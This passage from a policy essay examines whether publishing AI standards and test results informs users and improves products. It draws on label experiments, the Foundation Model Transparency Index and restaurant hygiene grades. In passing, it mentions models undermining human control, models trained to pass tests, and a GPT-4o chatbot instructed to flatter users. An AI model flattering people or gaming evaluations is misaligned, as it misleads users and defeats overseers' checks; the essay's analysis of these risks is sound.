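METR's new position also has drawbacks. Evaluators who work at a company's desks and on its computers may gradually come to share its assumptions, and they depend on its goodwill to keep their access. These drawbacks seem acceptable in exchange for evidence that nobody could get from outside, provided METR continues to publish the terms and its disagreements. The arrangement would be safer still if the access came from a law instead of an agreement that the company can end.

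### Does liability make companies write vaguer rules?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has an incentive to promise less. It could easily break a promise to repeat a test "every 90 days" by accident, whereas a promise to repeat it "at appropriate intervals" is almost impossible to break. If legal duties encourage vague wording, the standards companies must publish could be less informative than the voluntary ones they replaced.

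Anthropic's own documents give this objection some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy. Calvin says that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the weaker document contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. He also complains that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

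The separate document supports the objection, because it keeps a company's ambitious rules apart from the rules that the state can enforce. But the timing doesn't prove the law was the cause, and competition alone could explain why a company wanted fewer commitments. The fines are also too small to frighten a company of Anthropic's size. Bad publicity, or a private lawsuit that used a broken promise as evidence, would probably worry its lawyers more.

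The usual reply is that the law can set minimum content, so that a vague framework is itself a violation. SB 53 does this only in part. A company that left out any of the ten listed topics would violate it, but the law requires only a description of the company's approach to each. A developer could therefore describe its thresholds at length without giving a number. New York's new office could be stricter if it uses its power to write rules.

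Regulators would struggle to set good numerical thresholds for catastrophic risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A regulator who set a threshold today might pick a test that companies could train their models to pass. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public before people put too much faith in audits.

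The law could avoid this problem by setting a more modest minimum, requiring each company to publish its threshold, the test it uses, the version it tested, the result, and who decided to release the model. The company would still choose the numbers, as Microsoft's teams do under the Responsible AI Standard, but it couldn't substitute vague descriptions for them. Critics could then spot a foolish threshold and compare it with those of other companies.

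The reply is much stronger for everyday reliability, because a chatbot's accuracy in a dialect is far easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. Legislators had good reasons to start with the gravest dangers, but as a result they have so far required publication mainly where the measurements are worst. The vagueness of today's frameworks therefore doesn't show that publication duties can't work for ordinary products.

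### What to publish and what to keep secret

A company that wants to publish its standard, or has to, can choose how much to reveal. Publishing the full standard lets outsiders judge the rules themselves. A parent could have objected to Meta's passage on children without seeing any test results. But precise rules can show people how to stay just inside them, and parts of a standard may describe defences an attacker would want to know about.

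A summary, such as Microsoft's account of its 2026 Standard, largely avoids that drawback, but the company decides what to summarize. European law lets companies give the public a summary, which is reasonable only if an official reads the original.

If the phone company reports 88 percent accuracy in one dialect without publishing its standard, customers learn something useful about the product, but not whether the company considers that good enough. The company should therefore publish the threshold with the result, along with the date and version of the system, as the dispute over Meta's red-team report showed.

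An outside review is most useful when the reviewer can see the raw results and publish disagreements. METR's October review only partly met both conditions, but it still gave the public important information that was missing from the public report. A reviewer who only confirms that a company followed its own procedure adds much less, because the procedure may be poor.

The test questions should often stay secret, to avoid helping attackers and to prevent training to the test. But secrecy could also let a company quietly drop the questions its product failed. The company can prevent this with little effort by running the file of questions and thresholds through a hash function before testing. The function turns any file into a short string of characters, which the company publishes. Changing even one question would produce a different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct an unpredictable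 file from its string. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the string and confirm that the company tested what it said it would.

This proves only that the company didn't alter the questions afterwards. The auditor would still have to read the questions to judge whether they were good, and check the records to see whether the company reported every run. For the phone company, that might mean a few thousand messages in five dialects and a week or two of work by people who speak them.

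## Studies of whether published standards and test results raise trust

Suppose the phone company publishes its standard, along with the chatbot's accuracy in each dialect. This can change what customers do only if they learn that the document exists, understand it and believe it. They should then rely on the chatbot more if the results are good and less if they are bad. If 5 percent of customers hear of the document, half of those understand it, and half of those who understand it believe it, only one customer in 80 reaches that last step.

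No experiment appears to have followed users through all four steps, or to have tested a standard that an AI company wrote for its own products. The closest evidence comes from experiments on certification labels, marks showing that an outside body has checked a system. These experiments mainly test belief, because the researchers show people the label and explain what it means.

### Experiments on certification labels

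In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland whose ages and genders matched the census. Each person chose a low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and a high-stakes one, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. They rated how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label for digital services, and asked them to rate the systems again as if each had earned it.

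| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Trust without label | Trust with label | Willingness to use without label | Willingness to use with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 76.1 |

The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average.)

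However, the purpose of such a survey is easy to guess, so some people may have raised their second rating because they thought the researchers expected it. The study had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. The foundation behind the label also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards recruiting participants, though the researchers say they worked independently of it.

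In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by comparing separate groups. In their largest experiment, 846 participants, chosen to represent the United Kingdom by gender, age and ethnicity, read about fictional AI systems, such as one that screens job applications or recommends music. On a seven-point scale, trust in a system's competence averaged 5.06 with a label and 4.27 without one. Trust in its goodwill and integrity averaged 4.69 with a label and 3.75 without one. These differences are about 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations, well above the Swiss results.

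The comparison group may have lost some trust in the system, which would explain part of the effect. Its members read an explanation of what certification labels mean, followed by a statement that the system "has not received a certification label". The researchers did this so that everyone knew such labels existed, but the statement also works as a mild warning, and most real products carry no such statement.

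Two other studies found little or no effect. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that seals on an AI system generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. For *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. One group had a human adviser and the other three had an automated one. The researchers told the first of these three groups nothing about quality checks, the second that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, had certified the system, and the third that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the system worked correctly.

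| Adviser | Trust, 1 to 5 | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Automated, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Automated, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The three automated advisers did not differ significantly in either trust or money invested. The verified adviser had a higher median, but this could easily be due to chance. The difference was also not significant in a rank-based test, which suits such uneven data (p = 0.42).

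The wording of the labels may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Tausch and colleagues told participants in the certified group that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and gave the verified group a similar caveat. The British participants read only that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. If the caveats explain the difference in results, a company that honestly describes the limits of its tests should expect a smaller gain in trust than the more positive label studies suggest.

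Another explanation is that labels help only where trust is low to begin with. This fits the Swiss survey, in which the label had a larger effect for high-stakes systems. But de Almeida and colleagues found about the same effect at high and low stakes, so this explanation can't account for all the results.

All these labels came from outside the company. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, the government accounted for 49 percent of answers, a non-governmental organization for 37 percent and a company for only 5 percent. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), interviewees had mixed feelings about letting companies certify themselves. One wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label", while another liked the idea of checking a system against the certification framework. A company that publishes its own standard, as Tan and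 colleagues proposed, is the least popular kind of issuer, but unlike a bare seal, its standard can give readers such as the second interviewee something to check.

The labels also lacked the test results that the 2021 proposal would put in a model card. In the Digital Trust Label, "reliability" covers things like keeping a service running, so a chatbot that is always available but often wrong could do well on it. Interviewees noticed that the label had no measure of accuracy. One wanted to know whether an AI had been right 99 percent of the time or only 80 percent, and some worried that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". Only 55 percent of survey participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

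### Finding and understanding the documents

There seems to be no good evidence on how many users ever see a company's AI standard or a system card. Experiments can't supply it, because they pay people to read what the researchers show them. The New Mexico judge found that Meta's safety reports were hard to reach from its apps, and one of the Swiss interviewees said they often didn't read such notices. Companies could easily measure readership by publishing how many people open each card. If 50,000 people read the card for a chatbot with 500 million users, that would be one user in 10,000, and many of them would be journalists and researchers.

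More is known about whether people can use such documents. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system with a full report. Participants rated both on the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100, with about 68 as the average.

| Readers | Short card | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 63 | 49 |
| Developers | 67 | 59 |
| Compliance experts | 69 | 58 |

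Ordinary people gained most from the shorter format but still rated its ease of use slightly below average. Some participants also found the card too simple for complex decisions. These ratings don't measure understanding, since someone can find a card easy to use and still misread it.

People often misread labels. Of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, 11 roughly understood what the label meant by "security" and eight what it meant by "reliability". Only two understood "fair user interaction", which covers matters such as equal treatment and price discrimination. Tausch and colleagues describe an older example from online shopping. The WebTrust seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but customers took it as a sign that the products were good. A customer could make the same mistake with the phone company's standard by assuming that a chatbot that passed its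 privacy tests also answers billing questions correctly.

People also want checks they don't understand. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants most wanted verification seals, which they understood least. In the investment experiment, people with the mathematically verified adviser felt they understood better how it worked (3.30 out of 5, against 2.95 for those with no information), although hardly any of them could have followed such a proof. That feeling may have come from the word "proven", which would make it of little use.

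*Evaluation Cards* (2026) takes a more promising approach by turning gaps in technical records into plain sentences. For example, if a developer hasn't documented how it prompted a model during a test, the card includes a sentence saying so. Interviewees praised the approach for saving them time. The plain version is meant mainly for regulators, policy staff and other non-technical readers who use test results to make decisions, which is a more realistic audience than every chatbot user.

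Better understanding can reduce trust. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), researchers showed people charts of biased machine-learning models. When the charts made explicit how much each feature influenced the result and in which direction, people saw more of the bias. Their comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and their trust fell by 0.26. The drop in trust was a good outcome because the models were biased. A clear account of a poor product's test results should likewise reduce trust in the company somewhat.

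### From trust to reliance

Surveys of trust in AI are an uncertain guide to behavior, because many people evidently rely on AI without waiting for the assurances they say they want. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems. Most respondents said that assurances such as reliability monitoring would make them more willing. Yet about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

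The label studies point to a similar gap. In the Swiss survey, 81 percent preferred an AI system with a label, and 71 percent said they would be more likely to accept its decisions. But when the German participants showed their trust by choosing how much imaginary money to invest, a certificate made no significant difference to the amount. Investing imaginary money is closer to real behaviour than giving an opinion, but it is still hypothetical.

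The best recent experiment on this step tested a warning instead of a seal. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot. It was a version of GPT-4o, the model whose flattery forced OpenAI to withdraw an update in 2025, and the researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the whole conversation, which gave one of three messages:

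- The chatbot is AI and not human.
- The chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- The chatbot may do this, and such agreement has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first message had no detectable effect. The other two lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people said they would be slightly less likely to use the chatbot again. But the warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologize and repair the relationship, so the chatbot's flattery apparently still influenced them.

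The result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but a large one is very unlikely. The strongest warning could have reduced people's certainty that they were right by as much as 0.20 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. The finding matters for OpenAI's promise to explain the known limitations of its updates. A notice that a new version flatters people would be honest and would help reviewers, but it would be a poor substitute for fixing the model.

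*PaperTrail* (2026), a much smaller study, found the same pattern when it tested a tool that shows users the evidence behind an AI system's answers about academic papers. Participants' trust in the language model was 0.44 standard deviations lower with the tool, but their reliance on the answers didn't change significantly. The experiment had only 26 participants, who were short of time, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance.

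Published failure rates are closer to the 2021 proposal, but researchers do not seem to have tested how chatbot users behave after seeing a company's own rates. A review of related research in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) suggests that information about a system's accuracy can increase reliance on it, while signs of uncertainty can reduce that reliance. People are also more sensitive to whether a language model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. A chatbot that misreads a dialect in the same way every time may therefore seem dependable to someone who doesn't know the right answer.

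Experience probably affects trust more than any document does. After the investment decision, Tausch and colleagues told half the participants that the adviser had made money over five years and the other half that it had lost money. This changed trust substantially, whereas the quality checks had hardly affected it. The phone company's customers will likewise judge the chatbot mostly by whether it sorted out their last bill.

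Other studies have tested how disclosing the use of AI affects trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that such disclosure reduced trust in the person or organization that made it. It also describes a study in which detailed notices about the use of AI in news articles led readers to check sources more often but reduced trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred the detail. These findings do not show that publishing a standard lowers trust, because a chatbot's customers already know they are using AI, whereas readers do not expect to learn that a journalist used it.

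### How much companies publish

Users can't respond to information that companies don't publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models, from the training data to the effects after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of just under 41. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

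IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the criteria changed in 2025. Newly added companies such as xAI also pulled the average down. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Only a very large change in the questions could explain the fall in Meta's score from 60 to 31.

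Companies disclose test results more readily than much other information, but often without enough detail about their methods for others to reproduce the results. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot rule out overfitting. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score 95 with an unreliable model if it documented the model thoroughly.

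### Buyers, reviewers and regulators

Publishing standards and test results could still improve products for users who never read them, because the companies that buy the products might read them. For example, if a bank is considering a chatbot for its two million customers, one careful employee could read the test results and refuse to sign the contract if they are poor. Tan and colleagues predicted that companies buying NLP systems would insist on certified ones to protect themselves from lawsuits and damage to their brands.

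Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers some evidence that business buyers influence what AI companies disclose. The top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses. On average, the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosures about the data, labour and computing power behind their models. Business customers may well be asking for this information. However, the fourth company, Amazon, scored much lower overall than the other three, and 13 companies are too few to separate the influence of buyers from other differences between companies such as IBM and xAI. The gap between the two groups is also largest for disclosures about how companies build their models, which would be of little use to a bank that wants to know how often a chatbot misreads its customers.

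Reviewers can also get companies to disclose more by asking. For the 2024 index, the researchers asked companies to submit reports and spent months discussing them with staff. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Scores were lower a year later, which suggests that such gains can fade. Reviewers can also notice things that users never would, as METR did when it compared Anthropic's internal risk report with the public one.

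None of this shows that the products got better. For that, the best-known evidence comes from restaurants.

### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene, on cards to display to customers. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole improvement, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants themselves had become cleaner.

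This would strongly support the 2021 proposal. A restaurant owner who cleans the kitchen for fear of losing a few fussy customers protects everyone who eats there, including people who never look at the hygiene card. A company that fixed its chatbot for fear of one bad review would likewise protect all its users.

But the fall in illness probably had another cause. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, expanded the hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. When an outbreak ends, illness falls even if restaurants change nothing. For example, if a county normally has 100 admissions a year and an outbreak raises this to 125, the return to 100 is a 20 percent fall. Comparing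 Southern California with the north of the state doesn't correct for this, because the outbreak largely missed the north.

Ho and colleagues checked this explanation with a placebo test, looking for an effect where there couldn't be one. They found the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading. This is hard to reconcile with the original conclusion about illness.

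The grades may still have had some effect, since the reanalysis doesn't rule one out. Inspection scores rose, perhaps because kitchens got cleaner. But an inspector who knows that 90 points earns an A and 89 a B may also be tempted to raise an 89 to a 90. A company that publishes a threshold creates the same temptation for its own testers, who could get the essay scorer to pass by leaving out a spelling variant that it handles badly.

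The restaurant grades also had advantages that AI documents lack. Customers saw them when choosing where to eat, a single letter was easy to understand, and the inspectors worked for the county. If the health benefits of such a simple scheme are still in doubt after two decades of research, a long system card on a company's website can't be assumed to make a chatbot safer. The argument is somewhat stronger for business buyers, since a bank's purchasing department can study a document more closely than a diner choosing a restaurant would.

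### When more trust does harm

Trust is calibrated when people trust a system about as much as it deserves. A label that raises trust in good and bad systems alike improves calibration for some people and worsens it for others.

In a hypothetical example, a user gains one point from a chatbot's correct answer and loses four from a wrong one, because acting on bad advice is harmful. A good chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, so a user who relies on it gains an average of 0.75 points per question (0.95 − 0.05 × 4). A bad one is right 60 percent of the time, so a user who relies on it loses an average of 1 point (0.60 − 0.40 × 4). If a label raises the share of users who rely on either chatbot from 50 to 60 percent, then 10 more of every 100 users who ask a question will rely on the answer. On average, those 10 users gain a total of 7.5 points with the good chatbot and lose a total of 10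 with the bad one.

If half of the labelled chatbots are bad, the label does more harm than good. The harm and benefit balance when about 57 percent are good. Above that, the label helps on average but still harms everyone who uses a bad chatbot. Its value therefore depends mostly on how well the underlying test separates good systems from bad. The label experiments can't measure this because their systems were imaginary. With no real quality to judge, they also can't show whether a nine-point rise in trust was deserved.

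Labels can also lower trust in unlabelled systems that deserve it. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a missing label may mean that a product failed its audit or that nobody has audited it. In the British experiment, each participant rated two systems. Those who saw a label on one system gave the unlabelled one 3.92 out of 7 for competence, compared with 4.21 from those who saw no labels. The order was random, and de Almeida and colleagues seem to imply that half of the first group rated the unlabelled system before they saw the label, which makes the effect harder to interpret. A drop like this is useful if the unlabelled product is bad, but unfair to a small company that has a sound product and can't afford an audit.

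A better experiment would use two real chatbots, one known to be more accurate than the other. Some participants would see each chatbot's published test results and the rest would not. The researchers would then measure how often people relied on each one, and calculate

D = (G₁ − B₁) − (G₀ − B₀)

where G and B are the shares of people who rely on the good and bad chatbots, with the results (1) and without them (0). A label that raises both shares by 10 points has a D of zero, however much people like it. If reliance on the good chatbot rises from 50 to 55 percent and reliance on the bad one falls from 50 to 35 percent, D is 20 points, although people on average rely on the chatbots less than before.

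The same comparison works within one product. Suppose the phone company reports that its chatbot understands 95 percent of messages in the standard language and 88 percent in one dialect. Customers who write in the dialect might start to check what the chatbot has done with their requests, while other customers check a little less. Both groups would be better off, but average trust might not change, in which case a company that measured only the average would conclude that publishing the results had not helped.
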